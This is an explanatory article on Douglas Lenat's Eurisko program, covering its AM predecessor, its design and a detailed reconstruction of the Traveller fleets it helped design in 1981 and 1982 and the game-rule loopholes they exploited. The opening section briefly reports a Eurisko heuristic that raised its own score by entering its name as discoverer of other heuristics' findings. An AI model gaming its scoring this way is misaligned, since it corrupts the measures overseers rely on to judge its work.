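# Eurisko's Traveller fleets and the heuristic that credited itself

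## What was Eurisko, and what was the Traveller contest?

Eurisko was a computer program that searched for new concepts and new heuristics, which are rules of thumb that suggest, judge or reject an action without guaranteeing a correct result. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived it in 1976 and worked on it into the 1980s. He tried it on subjects including set theory, chip design and games, and on its own heuristics. People remember it mostly for two episodes. In 1981 and 1982, fleets of imaginary warships that Eurisko had helped to design won a national tournament of the science-fiction game Traveller by exploiting gaps in the rules. In separate work, one of its heuristics reached almost the highest possible score by entering its own name as a discoverer of what other heuristics had found. Writers have retold both stories for some forty years, and some details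 have changed.

### AM, the program before Eurisko

Eurisko grew out of Lenat's doctoral project, the program AM (Automated Mathematician). According to *The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1981), AM started with 115 concepts from set theory, the mathematics of collections, and 243 heuristics for proposing new concepts, filling in facts about them and rating how interesting they were. Lenat had it explore from there, with no theorem to prove.

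One of its heuristics is to take any function f with two inputs of the same kind, define g(x) = f(x, x), and study the result. With addition this gives doubling, and with multiplication it gives squaring. Another heuristic is to look for the inputs that give a function an extreme output. For the function that lists a number's divisors, very short lists are extreme, and the numbers with exactly two divisors are the primes.

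AM kept an agenda of small jobs, each listed with the reasons for doing it, and a job with several good reasons rose to the top. Each concept was a record with about twenty fields to fill in (examples, generalisations, analogies and so on), so the starting concepts alone made some 2,000 jobs. One job was to find examples of equal sets. AM tested random pairs of sets and found that hardly any were equal, which triggered a heuristic that added a new job, to find looser versions of equality. AM did this by dropping part of the definition of equality, and one of the weaker tests it produced was "has the same length as". AM went on to define the natural numbers, and later conjectured that every whole number factors into primes in only one way.

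AM then made fewer discoveries. Lenat counted 125 (62.5%) of the first 200 concepts it defined as acceptable, meaning that mathematicians had already named the concept and AM had found some nontrivial conjecture about it. Of the next 300 concepts, only 29 passed, which is under 10%. The journalist George Johnson gives the same figures and, in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), quotes Lenat on the sort of thing AM had begun to define, such as numbers that are both odd and even. The counting involved some judgement. Elsewhere in the 1981 report, Lenat puts the share of reasonable concepts among the first 200 at "about half", which is still far higher than the share among the next 300.

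Lenat's explanation was that AM had entered number theory with only set-theory heuristics. The definition of twin primes rests on primes, which rest in turn on divisors, multiplication, addition and the union of sets, and only the last of these had heuristics attached. He tested the idea by adding one heuristic by hand: a conjecture about a concept is more likely to be useful if it involves the operations used to define that concept. By this rule, a conjecture linking primes to multiplication is more promising than one linking primes to addition. AM produced 27 useful concepts and 220 poor ones with the rule, compared with 29 and 271 without it, so the share of useful concepts rose only from 9% to 11%. Lenat thought AM would need a few tens of new heuristics to keep up its early success rate over the next few hundred concepts. Each new field would need its own heuristics, so he wanted a program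 that could find them itself.

### Heuristics as concepts

AM could already create and modify concepts. The idea behind Eurisko was to treat heuristics as concepts too, so that the same machinery could work on them. Lenat's 1981 report includes a heuristic that makes something complex more specialised by finding the component that uses the most resources and replacing it with several narrower versions. This rule works on laboratory procedures, mathematical functions and heuristics, including itself.

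The format of the heuristics had to change first, because small mechanical changes to a rule written as a single block of code almost always produced a useless rule. As Lenat explains in his 1983 paper *EURISKO*, the program splits each heuristic into dozens of named fields. One field holds a quick test of whether the heuristic might be relevant, another holds a slower test of whether it is, and others hold the kinds of action it can take. Lenat called the whole record a unit and each field a slot. Every concept, heuristic and kind of slot has its own unit. Most slots contain the names of other units, so the knowledge base is a large web of cross-references.

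AM had a single agenda, while Eurisko had one for each broad topic, such as Number Theory or Games. Eurisko ran three nested loops. The outer loop chose a topic and stayed with it for anything from minutes to, rarely, days of computing time. The middle loop chose a task from that topic's agenda, such as "Find some examples of prime palindromes", and the inner loop chose heuristics that might help with the task. Each loop selected something, executed it and then reviewed the outcome in what Lenat called the post-mortem.

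For tasks it went like this:

1. *Select.* Eurisko re-rated the task at the top of the agenda, since some of the reasons for doing it might have gone stale. If the new rating fell below that of the second task, the first went back down the list and Eurisko repeated the check. It could ignore the tasks further down, because ratings almost never rose in the meantime.
2. *Execute.* The program gathered the heuristics attached to the concept in question and to its generalisations. It tested their conditions and carried out the actions of those that applied, until the heuristics were finished or the task had used up its allowance of time and memory.
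3. *Review.* Eurisko recorded how many heuristics had succeeded and what the work had cost. A failed task usually returned to the agenda, along with new tasks that might clear its way.

Eurisko also stored this loop as a unit, so in principle it could rewrite its own control structure. Lenat had wanted it to do this, but he reports that its attempts "always resulted in bugs". It did add some useful heuristics and kinds of slot, and Johnson reports that once Lenat had given it concepts about LISP, the programming language he had written it in, Eurisko modified parts of itself to run more efficiently.

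### The energy gun

To prepare Eurisko for Traveller, Lenat added 146 units by hand. They covered weapons, defences, types of damage, and general notions such as a game and a fleet. One of them, EnergyGun, describes a ship's weapon that fires superheated gas. Lenat typed it in on 4 June 1981, a month before the tournament, by editing a copy of the unit for nuclear missiles. His 1983 paper prints it in full, and these are some of its slots:

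| Slot | Value | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| IsA | DefensiveWeaponType, OffensiveWeaponType, PhysGameObj | The classes to which an energy gun belongs |
| Worth | 100 (initially 500) | How useful energy guns are on a ship |
| MyWorth | 400 (initially 500) | How useful the unit has been to Eurisko |
| AttackInfo | EnergyGunAttackInfo | The name of another unit, which holds the gun's chances of hitting |
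| MyCreator | DLenat | The person or heuristic that made the unit |

Both kinds of worth run from 0 to 1000, and they fell for unrelated reasons. The one called Worth rates the energy gun. Many simulated battles showed that a player could buy enough armour to make a ship immune to energy guns, and from then on almost every ship had that much armour. Ships that still carried energy guns were at a serious disadvantage and lost, so the gun's Worth fell from 500 to 100.

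MyWorth rates the unit as a piece of data. At one point Eurisko picked EnergyGun as a candidate for modification and spent some time building analogies between it and other weapons. The analogies produced little, so EnergyGun's MyWorth dropped from 500 to 400. So a weapon could be nearly worthless in battle while its unit was still a fairly good starting point for new ideas.

The prefix "My" has the same meaning in other slots. A Creator slot would hold the name of the energy gun's inventor in the game's imaginary history, while MyCreator holds the name of whoever typed the unit in, or of the heuristic that synthesised it. Johnson reports that all the MyCreator slots held Lenat's name at the start, and that the names of heuristics filled more and more of them as Eurisko ran. Lenat kept such records so that heuristics could look for patterns in them, for instance in everything one person had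 entered.

These scores could also lead Eurisko to a sound rule for the wrong reason. Energy guns had a poor record and cannot hit at long range, so Eurisko drew the heuristic that a weapon that cannot hit at all at one range is probably not worth having in large numbers. But the guns were useless because of armour. Lenat calls the inference mistaken, though he considers the heuristic a good one.

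### Designing a fleet

Traveller is a science-fiction role-playing game from Game Designers' Workshop. Its rulebook *High Guard* covers the design of large ships and the battles between them. *Trillion Credit Squadron* (TCS), a 1981 booklet, uses those rules for a contest in which each player designs a war fleet on a budget of one trillion credits (Lenat equates a credit roughly with a dollar), and the fleets fight. Lenat counted about 200 pages of rules across the three booklets a contestant needed.

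Everything on a ship, including armour, takes up part of the hull's volume, which the game measures in tons. Nearly everything costs money, and much of it also needs power or crew. A ship of M tons with a power plant rated P needs 0.01 × M × P tons of fuel for the plant, according to the Traveller Wiki's *Errata High Guard*, a compilation of corrections to the rulebook. A 10,000-ton ship with a plant rated 5 therefore needs 500 tons of fuel. A faster ship needs a bigger plant, because the engine cannot perform above the plant's rating, and a bigger plant needs more fuel. Weapons need gunners, whose quarters also take up tonnage.

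Power is also scarce. Weapons, screens and the ship's computer all draw on the power plant, and the power left over determines agility, the ship's rating for dodging fire. In the wiki's corrected design for the Kinunir, a 1,250-ton cruiser, the rating for defence against nuclear missiles had to drop from 5 to 4 just to keep agility at 1.

Johnson says a single ship has about fifty factors, and Lenat allows about ten values for each. Those figures would give about 10^50 possible ships, and a fleet could have up to a hundred ships. The rules forbid many of the combinations, but too many remain to search by brute force.

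The fleet as a whole also had to meet conditions. Ships able to take on and process their own fuel had to account for at least 10% of the fleet's fuel tonnage. The fleet also needed a minimum range for travel between stars, which in Traveller requires a jump drive. Jump drives and their fuel are bulky, and a ship without them has more room for weapons and armour, as McKinney (2008) points out in *High Guard III*, an unofficial revision of the rulebook that adds some later weapons. Without a minimum range, players would have had good reason to leave the drives out. Tom R, a member of a Traveller mailing list, quotes the minimum range requirement from an official correction to the TCS tournament rules.

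### How the ships fight

At the start of each turn, both players divide their ships between a battle line and a reserve. Ships in the line exchange fire, while those in the reserve stay out of reach unless the enemy breaks through. A die roll decides who has the initiative, and the next step sets the range at long or short. Players may then try to withdraw ships from the battle before the shooting starts.

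The main weapons differ in what they damage and in what stops them. Lasers, energy guns and missiles with ordinary explosives damage the outside of a ship. Nuclear missiles and particle accelerators, which fire beams of charged particles, also cause radiation damage. Meson guns fire particles that pass through armour and decay inside the target, causing explosions there. A ship can defend itself against missiles with its own lasers and energy guns, or with sandcasters, which throw out clouds of grains that also weaken incoming laser and energy fire. A nuclear damper makes nuclear warheads harmless, and a meson screen makes mesons decay too early.

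Small weapons sit in turrets and larger ones in bays. The largest, the spinal mount, is a single weapon built along the length of the ship, and it can wreck another vessel with one shot. Players group the smaller weapons into batteries that fire together. All the turrets in a battery must carry the same weapons, and a battery with more weapons gets a higher rating, so a designer has to choose between a few strong batteries and many weak ones.

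According to the numbers Lenat typed into the unit EnergyGunAttackInfo, the weakest energy gun battery hits at short range on a roll of 8 or more with two dice, a chance of 15 in 36, or 42%. The strongest needs 4 or more, a 92% chance. The target's size and agility and the difference between the two ships' computers shift these odds. A shot that hits must still get past the defences. Against the strongest sandcaster battery, the weakest energy gun needs a 12 to do so, which makes its overall chance of hitting and getting through about one in 86 before any adjustment.

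Most hits lower a ship's ratings. A hit on the weapons removes one battery, or weakens it if it is the last of its type. Fuel hits drain a percentage of the tanks' full capacity. A hit on the power plant also lowers agility by one point, and once the plant's rating reaches zero the ship can neither fire nor move. The crew rating rises one step for every tenfold increase in the number of people aboard. Under the published rules, a crew hit lowered that rating. The Traveller Wiki calls this "a rather unrealistic method" and substitutes another.

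### The 1981 tournament

Eurisko entered a tournament at Origins, a games convention in San Mateo, California, over the 4 July weekend of 1981. The tournament was single elimination over six rounds, which allows up to 64 players. The winner of each battle started the next round with their original fleet fully restored. Most battles lasted two to four hours, but Lenat thought most of them were tactically trivial because the designs of the two fleets decided the result.

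Lenat and Johnson both treat the event as the national championship, but there may have been more than one. *Note to Self* (2025), a post on a hobby blog, reports three national TCS contests in 1981, with no play-off between the winners. The other two were at Gen Con East in New Jersey and Gen Con XIV in Wisconsin. The post was written more than 40 years later, but it gives the venues and names all three winners.

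Players still ask which edition of *High Guard* applied at the 1981 tournament. The answer matters to anyone checking a design, because the second edition, published in 1980, completely replaced the 1979 chapters on ship construction and combat. The tournament very probably used the second edition as amended by the TCS booklet. That edition was already out by 1981, and the booklet contains rulings that amend it. A forum member called petedavies observed that the publisher could not have made the 1980 changes in response to the 1981 tournament, a claim petedavies had read. In the forum thread *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, a contributor rebuilt one of the ships from San Mateo under the 1980 rules and got a price of 12,923 million credits, within 1% of the published 13,030 million. A statement from the organisers would be better evidence.

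The technology level is better documented. Traveller grades technology on a numbered scale, and a tournament's limit determines which components a designer may use. A reader of the TCS booklet in the same thread gives the 1981 maximum as 12, and the published listing of Lenat's fleet gives the same number. At level 12, a player could not use the Model/7 computer, which becomes available at level 13, or the black globe, an energy-absorbing barrier listed at level 15 in the wiki's Kinunir design.

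## What was in the 1981 fleet, and which rules did it exploit?

Lenat's fleet had 96 ships, and 75 of them were copies of one design, a slow, heavily armoured missile ship inside a hollowed-out asteroid. The game's publisher printed the whole fleet in issue 10 of its magazine, the *Journal of the Travellers' Aid Society*, calling it the "most unique" fleet without mentioning the computer. The listing that players now share online comes through *HG Starships*, a 1995 mailing-list discussion by Munn, Clark and colleagues. One of them posted it from a file that other players had compiled, and the numbers and tonnages Clark gave from the magazine itself match that file.

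| Class | Ships | Tons | Hull | Armour | Agility | Main weapons | Price each (million credits, MCr) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | Rock | 18 | 2 | Many small missile batteries | 13,030 |
| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | Wedge | 11 | 4 | Seven large missile batteries | 17,584 |
| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | Rock | 14 | 0 | Spinal meson gun | 22,291 |
| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | Wedge | 11 | 0 | Spinal particle accelerator | 27,802 |
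| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | Rock | 18 | 6 | One large missile battery | 897 |
| Bee | 3 | 99 | Rock | 10 | 0 | Two small missile batteries | 128 |

The Eurisko class has 18 points of armour. Its rock hull provides 6, and the designer bought the other 12. In the rebuilt version from *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, the hull costs MCr 8, while the extra armour costs MCr 4,329, a third of the ship's price. The drawback of a rock hull is that 35% of its volume is unusable.

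The number of missile batteries on each Eurisko is uncertain. The listing gives it as V, which normally stands for 29, but Lenat wrote of "50 or so" weapon batteries on a ship. The contributor who rebuilt the design found that the ship needed a crew of 108 with 29 missile batteries and 133 with 54. The printed crew is 131, so 54 is the better guess. The contributor suspects that Lenat gave V a special meaning in a note that the magazine left out.

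### The specialist ships

Lenat explained the purpose of the Wasp and the Queller, both discussed below with the final. The roles of the other classes are players' inferences from the listing. One player in the forum thread *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981* (collins355) identifies the Cisor as the fleet's ship-killer. Its meson gun fires through armour, so it could destroy another fleet of rocks. The same player notes that ships of 20,000 tons or more are easier to hit, which would explain why the Cisor is 20 tons below that size.

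The player thinks the Garter was a tanker that the fleet needed to meet the 10% refuelling rule, and the listing supports this. The fuel had to come from a gas giant's atmosphere, where a wedge-shaped hull can collect it and a rock cannot. If one set of drop tanks (external fuel tanks that a ship can jettison) is counted for every ship that used them, the four Garters and three Quellers hold 10.7% of the fleet's tankage, and removing any one of them would bring the share below 10%. These seven ships also carried the Wasps and Bees, which have no jump drives.

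Nobody has found a good use for the Bee, a fighter that cannot dodge. Players in several discussions guess that it was there to use up leftover money.

### Did the fleet fit the budget?

At the printed prices, the 75 Euriskos alone cost MCr 977,279 of the MCr 1,000,000 allowed. The other 21 ships bring the total to MCr 1,226,848, 23% over budget.

The likely answer is a discount for repeated designs. In the rebuilt version, each copy of a ship costs 80% of its nominal price, and each class has a one-off charge of 21% of that price. These are the figures one would get if the first ship of a class cost full price plus a 1% design fee, and each later ship cost 80%. Applied to the whole listing, they give:

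- 80% of MCr 1,226,848 for the 96 ships: MCr 981,479
- 21% of MCr 81,733, the price of one ship from each class: MCr 17,164
- Total: MCr 998,643

The total is about 0.14% under the trillion-credit limit, and a set of drop tanks for every ship that used them would add only about MCr 510. The total would be unlikely to fall so close to the limit if no such discount existed. With the discount, the Eurisko class took about 78% of the budget.

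### The usual battle

Most opponents brought about 20 ships, each with one huge spinal mount, light armour, fairly high agility and many smaller energy weapons. Lenat described what he called the most common course of a battle against such a fleet:

| | Lenat's fleet | Opponent | Share of Lenat's fleet lost since the previous row | Share of opponent's fleet lost since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
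| Start | 96 | 20 | | |
| After 1 exchange of fire | 81 | 15 | 16% | 25% |
| After 2 | 70 | 11 | 14% | 27% |
| After 4 | 46 | 1 | 34% | 91% |

A fifth exchange destroyed the last enemy ship.

In the first exchange, Lenat lost 15 ships and sank five. His 15 were a smaller share of his fleet than the five were of his opponent's, so the opponent's firepower shrank faster. In the second exchange, the opponent's 15 remaining ships sank only 11 of Lenat's.

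Pete, in *CT Only*, a forum thread about the tournaments, credits the win to Lanchester's law. This is a model of combat in which each side's losses are proportional to the number of enemy ships firing. Suppose x ships fight y ships. Each of the x ships destroys a enemies per exchange, and each of the y ships destroys b. If firing is continuous, then

dx/dt = −by and dy/dt = −ax,

which means that ax² − by² stays the same throughout the battle. If it is positive, the x side wins. The quality of the ships enters this formula once, while their number is squared.

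Lenat's totals include the 21 specialist ships, which he did not need to bring into the line in a normal battle. The other 75 ships fired and sank five enemy ships in the first exchange, so a is 5/75, or about 0.067. The 20 enemy ships sank 15, so b is 0.75. One enemy ship was therefore about 11 times as destructive as one Eurisko. Even so, ax² is 375 and by² is 300, so the Euriskos win. About 67 of them would have evenly matched the 20 enemy ships.

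The model fits Lenat's second exchange well, but his later figures are harder to explain. Between the second and fourth exchanges he lost 24 ships to a fleet that had only 11 left. If each enemy ship could sink one Eurisko per exchange, as he suggests, they could have sunk at most 22, even if all 11 survived to fire twice. He may have been rounding, or the smaller enemy weapons may have finished off damaged ships. Johnson gives the same totals, fifty ships lost for nineteen, and says they come from the tournament's first battle.

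### Legal choices that few players made

The contestants laughed at the fleet, but its basic plan did not rely on a trick. Lenat reports that the game's designers had used linear programming, a standard method for finding the best mix under fixed limits, and had concluded that a fleet of about 20 giant ships was best. Most entrants brought similar fleets.

Hollow asteroids, heavy armour and large numbers of cheaper ships were ordinary options in the rulebook. In a forum discussion led by Spinward Flow, one player argues that a designer at technology level 12 had to choose between armour and agility, and that power plants at that level made spinal mounts expensive. On this view, a fleet of armoured missile ships was a reasonable choice under the contest's conditions.

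The runner-up in San Mateo had a similar fleet, with heavy armour, low agility and few large weapons, though Lenat calls the design less extreme than his own. Doug Housman, who ran Trillion Credit Squadron events, drafted rule changes the following winter. In that draft, *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (1982), he wrote that the "Rocks" won tournaments in 1981, against many people's expectations, and that the nuclear missile was the best weapon.

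This is hard to reconcile with *Note to Self*, in which the winners of the other two national contests have conventional fleets. Housman's account deserves more weight because he wrote it within months of the events, though he may have meant smaller tournaments. In either case, armoured rocks were not unique to Eurisko.

Housman also thought spinal mounts were a poor buy, but for a different reason. Weapon hits reduced them too quickly to justify their cost. This was partly a fault in the damage rules, so the case for leaving out spinal mounts depended on that fault as well as on price.

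### The solitary laser

A hit destroyed one battery if there were several, but only lowered a lone battery's rating by one step. Hans Rancke-Madsen, who took part in the discussion with Munn and colleagues, says the defender could also choose which weapon took the hit. A lone battery could therefore absorb several hits that would otherwise each have destroyed a missile battery.

Each Eurisko had one laser battery rated 3 and one energy weapon battery rated 4. Together they could absorb seven one-step hits before the ship had to lose a missile battery. In the rebuilt design, the two cost MCr 5 and take up three tons in total. Their use in absorbing hits also explains why every main ship carried an energy weapon even though the Eurisko program had lowered the Worth of energy guns to 100. Lenat says the laser was there to absorb damage and was of no use in combat.

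This is a true loophole, because the benefit came from how the rules recorded damage and matched nothing in the imagined battle. But designers knew about it. Housman complained that they were buying single batteries "not to fight with" but to exploit this rule. He was writing about designers in general, so Lenat's opponents may have done the same.

### Free missiles

Missiles cost and weighed nothing, and a turret could reload indefinitely. Housman called this easily the greatest problem in the game. A ship with 54 missile batteries could fire them all in every exchange without using any storage space.

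The rule mattered less to Eurisko's usual victories than one might expect. Housman suggested limiting each turret to ten turns of fire, with any further missiles stored in magazines at 30 to the ton. The battle Lenat describes ended after five exchanges, so his ships could have fought it under that limit without magazines.

Housman had seen games go past 400 turns without a result. To keep firing that long, the 108 triple turrets of the rebuilt Eurisko would need about 4,200 tons of magazines, well over half of the usable space inside the rock. Free missiles were a real gap in the rules, but they gave Lenat a large advantage only if he needed to prolong a battle.

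### Fuel outside the ship

A contestant's fleet had to be capable of jump-3, a jump of up to three units of distance on the game's map. Fuel for this takes 30% of a ship's tonnage, which for a bare Eurisko is 3,330 tons. The rebuilt ship has only 61 tons to spare, so Lenat put the jump fuel in drop tanks holding 5,550 tons and kept only 555 tons of fuel inside the ship for the power plant.

The tanks also explain why the listing gives the Eurisko a jump rating of 5 when the required rating was 3. A 666-ton jump drive is 6% of the bare hull, enough for a rating of 5, but only 4% of the ship with its tanks attached, which gives a rating of 3. The listing's second code is for the ship with tanks and shows the 3.

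Kenneth Hagler, another contributor to the 1995 discussion, thought this was a terrible way to build a navy, because an enemy could shoot off the tanks, withdraw to a safe distance and wait 30 days for the power plants to run out of fuel. He accepted that this did not matter in a single tournament battle, where the fleet had to be able to arrive but did not have to be able to leave.

Players still argue about whether the tanks were fair. One contributor to Pete's thread thinks the organisers should have disqualified the fleet for failing to meet the jump requirement realistically. Another replies that the fleet complied with the rules as written, and Pete agrees.

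The Eurisko's large drop tank also had a precedent. The forum thread *What is a Safari Ship?* cites the Gazelle, a warship the publisher had described before 1981, with a hull of roughly 240 tons and a 160-ton tank. Its tank was about 67% of the size of the hull, compared with 50% for the Eurisko. The publisher had plainly accepted large drop tanks, so the Eurisko's design broke no rule. Lenat instead exploited the scope of the contest, in which a ship never had to fight twice without a full refit.

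### Crews of 101

Lenat's other example is a casualty rule that, as he describes it, cut the number of people on a ship to the next lower power of ten after a crew hit. A crew of 370 fell to 100, and a crew of 82 fell to 10. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The first crew hit killed one person, and the remaining 100 could still run the ship.

No ship in the listing clearly fits these numbers. The printed crews are 131 for the Eurisko, 170 for the Garter, 263 for the Queller, 19 for the Wasp and 2 for the Bee. The online copy has a question mark for the Cisor's crew.

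The Eurisko might still have used the trick. Its listing includes 35 marines. If they are part of the crew of 131, the ship needs only 96 people to run it and would still have enough after a hit reduced the crew to 100. But the rebuilt ship with 54 missile batteries needs 133 crew in addition to the marines. If that reading is right, a hit would leave the ship about 30 people short.

The second reading fits Lenat's count of 50 or so batteries better, so the trick probably did not protect the main class in the form he describes. He may have simplified the example, or taken it from a design that did not reach the final fleet. The loophole looks real, but its effect on the tournament is unproven.

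### The road to the final

In *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense*, the journalist Cade Metz describes several hundred players in a banquet hall, with paper game pieces on the tables and the tournament bracket on the wall. The bracket had room for only 64 entrants, so many of those people must have been watching or playing something else.

Lenat's first opponent fought, but the second did some calculations and resigned without firing a shot. The next three gave up in the first or second exchange of fire, and the last also resigned before any shots were fired. Most of Lenat's matches therefore took only a few minutes.

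This makes it hard to accept Lenat's claim that the five-exchange battle was the most common one in the tournament. By his own account, only the first opponent could have fought that long. The others may have resigned because they expected the same result.

### The ship that nobody could hit

In the final, the opponent also had armoured ships, so large numbers and thick armour no longer gave Lenat a clear advantage. His specialist ships mattered for the first time.

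The Wasp is a small ship with an agility of 6. Its size, agility and computer all raised the number an attacker had to roll on two dice to hit it. Once that number went above 12, most weapons could not hit. Housman confirms that some ships were statistically impossible to hit under the 1981 rules, except with a spinal mount. Eurisko came across the idea when a lifeboat survived one of its simulated battles.

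A ship like this could do little damage alone, but two other rules made it valuable. Ships in the reserve were safe as long as the battle line held, and damaged ships could make repairs during the battle. Lenat explained to his opponent what he would do if he started to lose:

1. He would leave a Wasp alone in the line and withdraw the rest of the fleet to the reserve.
2. The opponent would keep shooting at the Wasp and missing, so he could not reach the ships behind it.
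3. The damaged ships would finish their repairs and return to the line, and the battle would in effect begin again.
4. Lenat would repeat this until the dice favoured him, and then let the battle run to its end.

The opponent had no fast ship to hide behind and no weapon suited to destroying one. Only Lenat could restart a battle that went badly. If he had even a 10% chance of winning each time, he would have about a 90% chance of at least one win in 22 attempts. The opponent did his own calculations and surrendered.

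The trick was especially useful against another fleet of rocks, because repair helps only ships that survive, and missiles tended to strip the weapons from an armoured ship without destroying it. Against the usual fleet of 20 giants, whose spinal mounts destroyed Euriskos outright, there would have been much less to repair.

The fleet also included Quellers in case an opponent had the same idea. The Queller carried a particle accelerator, which most players ignored because its broad beam glanced off heavy armour, but it was easy to aim at a small ship. Lenat was a little disappointed that no one else had brought such a ship.

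His descriptions of both classes differ from the printed listing. He mentions a single defensive ship with no armour, but the listing has seven Wasps, each with 18 points of armour and a large missile battery. He says the ship-killer had no armour and one enormous weapon, but the listed Queller has 11 points of armour and dozens of small batteries. The listing is the better guide to what he took to San Mateo, and the paper may describe earlier versions from the simulations.

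The Wasp tactic has the fewest defenders of any of the fleet's tricks. Pete thinks it was far over the line, though he considers the rest of the fleet to be within both the letter and the spirit of the rules. He thinks the referee should have forbidden the tactic and let the two armoured fleets fight, and that Lenat might have won anyway. Lenat had the Cisors' four meson guns, which could destroy a rock.

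The tactic might also have failed against a better-prepared opponent. A player in the discussion with Spinward Flow argues that a few large missile batteries or particle accelerators would have destroyed the screening ship. Lenat had called it unhittable by any "reasonable" enemy ship, which did not rule out an unusual one like his own Queller. The finalist had few large weapons, and because he resigned, nobody found out whether a Wasp could have held the line alone.

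## How were the rules changed, and how did Eurisko win again in 1982?

For the 1982 tournament the organisers banned repairs during battle, which made the unhittable ship from the 1981 final almost useless. They changed other rules too, but no complete set of the 1982 rules has been found. The best guide to what they were considering is a list of changes that Housman drafted after the first year of tournaments. A copy dated 4 February 1982, five months before the contest, survives in an archive of files from a Stanford computer. The copy's directory name combines AM, the name of Lenat's earlier program, with his initials, DBL.

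Housman made 15 numbered points and mentioned neither Lenat nor Eurisko. Some of the points addressed problems that had nothing to do with Lenat's fleet. Players had tried to get round a limit on pilots by using robots. One game had run 550 rounds with no result, while others had got through only three rounds in five hours. Lenat writes that the organisers changed the rules to eliminate the oddities Eurisko had found, but Housman was also trying to fix a contest that was hard to run.

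The document is only a draft. Housman had tried the changes in consolation rounds, where he says players liked them and brought more varied ships. He planned to keep them in consolation play during 1982 and to move them into the main contest if they became official.

Two people added comments to the file and signed them only BE and THS. Both had evidently talked to Housman about the changes. BE refers to "one of our conversations" with him, and THS twice says the text differs from what he or she expected. Since the file was in Lenat's directory, people close to the Eurisko project were probably discussing the new rules with the man drafting them months before the tournament.

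### What the draft would have done to the 1981 fleet

Housman called the repair rules ungainly and unrealistically fast, and he wanted to drop them from tournaments. Without repairs, a lone Wasp could still have held the line while damaged ships sheltered behind it, but those ships would have returned to battle still damaged. Repairs may also explain some of the endless games. In a thread started by Pete, one player estimates that after about 65 rounds, two fleets of Euriskos would each be repairing damage as fast as they suffered it.

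To deal with ships that were impossible to hit, Housman proposed that a roll of 12 on two dice should always hit a fighter. The Wasp might have escaped this rule, because it was a 1,000-ton ship and players usually reserve the word "fighter" for craft under 100 tons. BE suggested a version that covered every ship. An attacker who rolled 12 could roll again and add 6 to the second result. If a missile battery needed 13 to hit a Wasp, its chance would rise from zero to

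1/36 × 21/36 ≈ 1.6%,

because the second roll would have to be 7 or more. That is a small chance for one battery, but 20 Euriskos with 54 batteries each would score about 17 hits in every exchange of fire. Some of the hits might still fail to damage a Wasp, which had 18 points of armour.

Another proposed rule would have let an attacker who rolled 2 on the damage tables reroll with the target's armour reduced by 6. Low rolls on these tables do the most harm, and armour adds to the roll. BE gave the example of a ship with 20 points of armour, against which even a 2 normally has no effect. On the second roll the armour would count as 14, so a 4 would damage a weapon, though a 9 would still do nothing. This would have given small weapons a slight chance against the thickest armour, including that of the Eurisko class.

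The proposal on single batteries threatened Lenat's design more directly. A hit would destroy any battery mounted in turrets, even the only one of its type, unless the ship was under 500 tons. Each Eurisko's one laser battery and one energy weapon battery would then have absorbed two hits in total, compared with seven under the old rule.

Housman's limit on free missiles would have been only a small handicap for Lenat. BE mentions that they had discussed ending battles after 30 turns, so a ship would have needed magazines for the 20 turns after its turrets ran out. The rebuilt Eurisko's 108 triple turrets would have needed 6,480 missiles for those turns, or 216 tons at 30 missiles per ton. The rebuilt ship has only 61 tons to spare, so its designer would have had to remove something, but 216 tons is about 2% of the ship.

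Drop tanks would have been a bigger expense. Housman wanted every fleet to bring tugs for its tanks, with engines strong enough to move the tug and its load at 1 G, the lowest rated acceleration. A 500-ton tug with the best engines allowed could tow 2,500 tons, five times its own tonnage. The 1981 fleet had about 510,000 tons of drop tanks, counting one set for each ship that used them. Its four Garters had the best engines and could have towed 240,000 tons at that ratio. The remaining 270,000 tons would have required another 54,000 tons of tugs, about the tonnage of five Euriskos.

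The draft would also have helped the kind of fleets that Lenat had beaten. Only one weapon hit in 20 would fall on a spinal mount, starting with the eleventh, so a swarm of missile ships would have taken longer to disarm an opponent's giant ships. Those ships could have kept destroying a rock with each shot. THS had expected dice to decide which hits counted against the spinal mount, and worried that a fixed order would lead to disputes.

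### Which changes did the organisers adopt?

The ban on repairs is the clearest match between the draft and the rules used in 1982. Lenat describes another change in *The Nature of Heuristics II*, a companion paper printed just before the Eurisko paper in the same 1983 journal volume. He writes that the 1981 plan used warships as fuel tenders behind the line, where they could swap places with damaged ships at the front. The organisers then made the exchange slower. Housman's draft similarly proposed a safe area from which ships would take four turns to reach the battle, facing a turn of particle accelerator fire on the way without being able to shoot back.

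| Change | Evidence that it applied in 1982 |
|---|---|
| No repairs during battle | Lenat reports it as adopted |
| Slower exchange between the front and the rear | Lenat reports a change of this kind in the companion paper |
| An agility rating for the whole fleet that affects the battle | Lenat describes it in later recollections, and BE's notes mention such a rating |
| Cheaper large weapons | Lenat reports it, but the draft does not propose it |
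| Tugs for drop tanks | None known |
| Missile magazines, rerolls and the loss of single batteries | None known |

The cheaper weapons may have had nothing to do with Eurisko. The TCS booklet had already raised the maximum technology level to 13 for 1982 and 14 for 1983. A contributor to *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* points out that power is much cheaper at level 13, which makes spinal mounts and agility cheaper too. Lenat credits the rule changes, and he may have been thinking of the new technology level.

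Drop tanks apparently remained legal for another year. Lenat expected the organisers to eliminate them in July 1983, and according to the same forum thread, tournaments allowed them in both 1981 and 1982. BE also reports a compromise that Housman had described in conversation. Under it, a ship could meet the jump requirement by dropping its tanks as it jumped, provided it could also jump one unit with the tanks attached. The Eurisko class would have passed easily, since the listing gives it a jump rating of 3 with its tanks.

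### How much warning did Lenat have?

Lenat told Johnson in 1984 that the organisers did not announce the final rules until "a week or so before the next tournament". He said a week would not have been enough in 1981, when the program needed longer to settle on a winning fleet. By 1982 it had general heuristics about the game that still applied under new rules.

The February draft does not contradict him, because Housman did not know which of his proposals would become official. But it weakens the impression that Lenat had only a week to respond to an unfamiliar game. The file was in his directory five months before the tournament, and it explicitly proposed the ban on repairs. He could also have learned the technology level from the TCS booklet a year in advance. The dates do not show whether he read the draft or ran Eurisko on any of its proposals.

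He had early notice of the following year's changes too. His Eurisko paper, published in 1983, already lists the end of drop tanks among the rules for that July. So the organisers seem to have told contestants the direction of the changes well ahead, even if the final wording came late.

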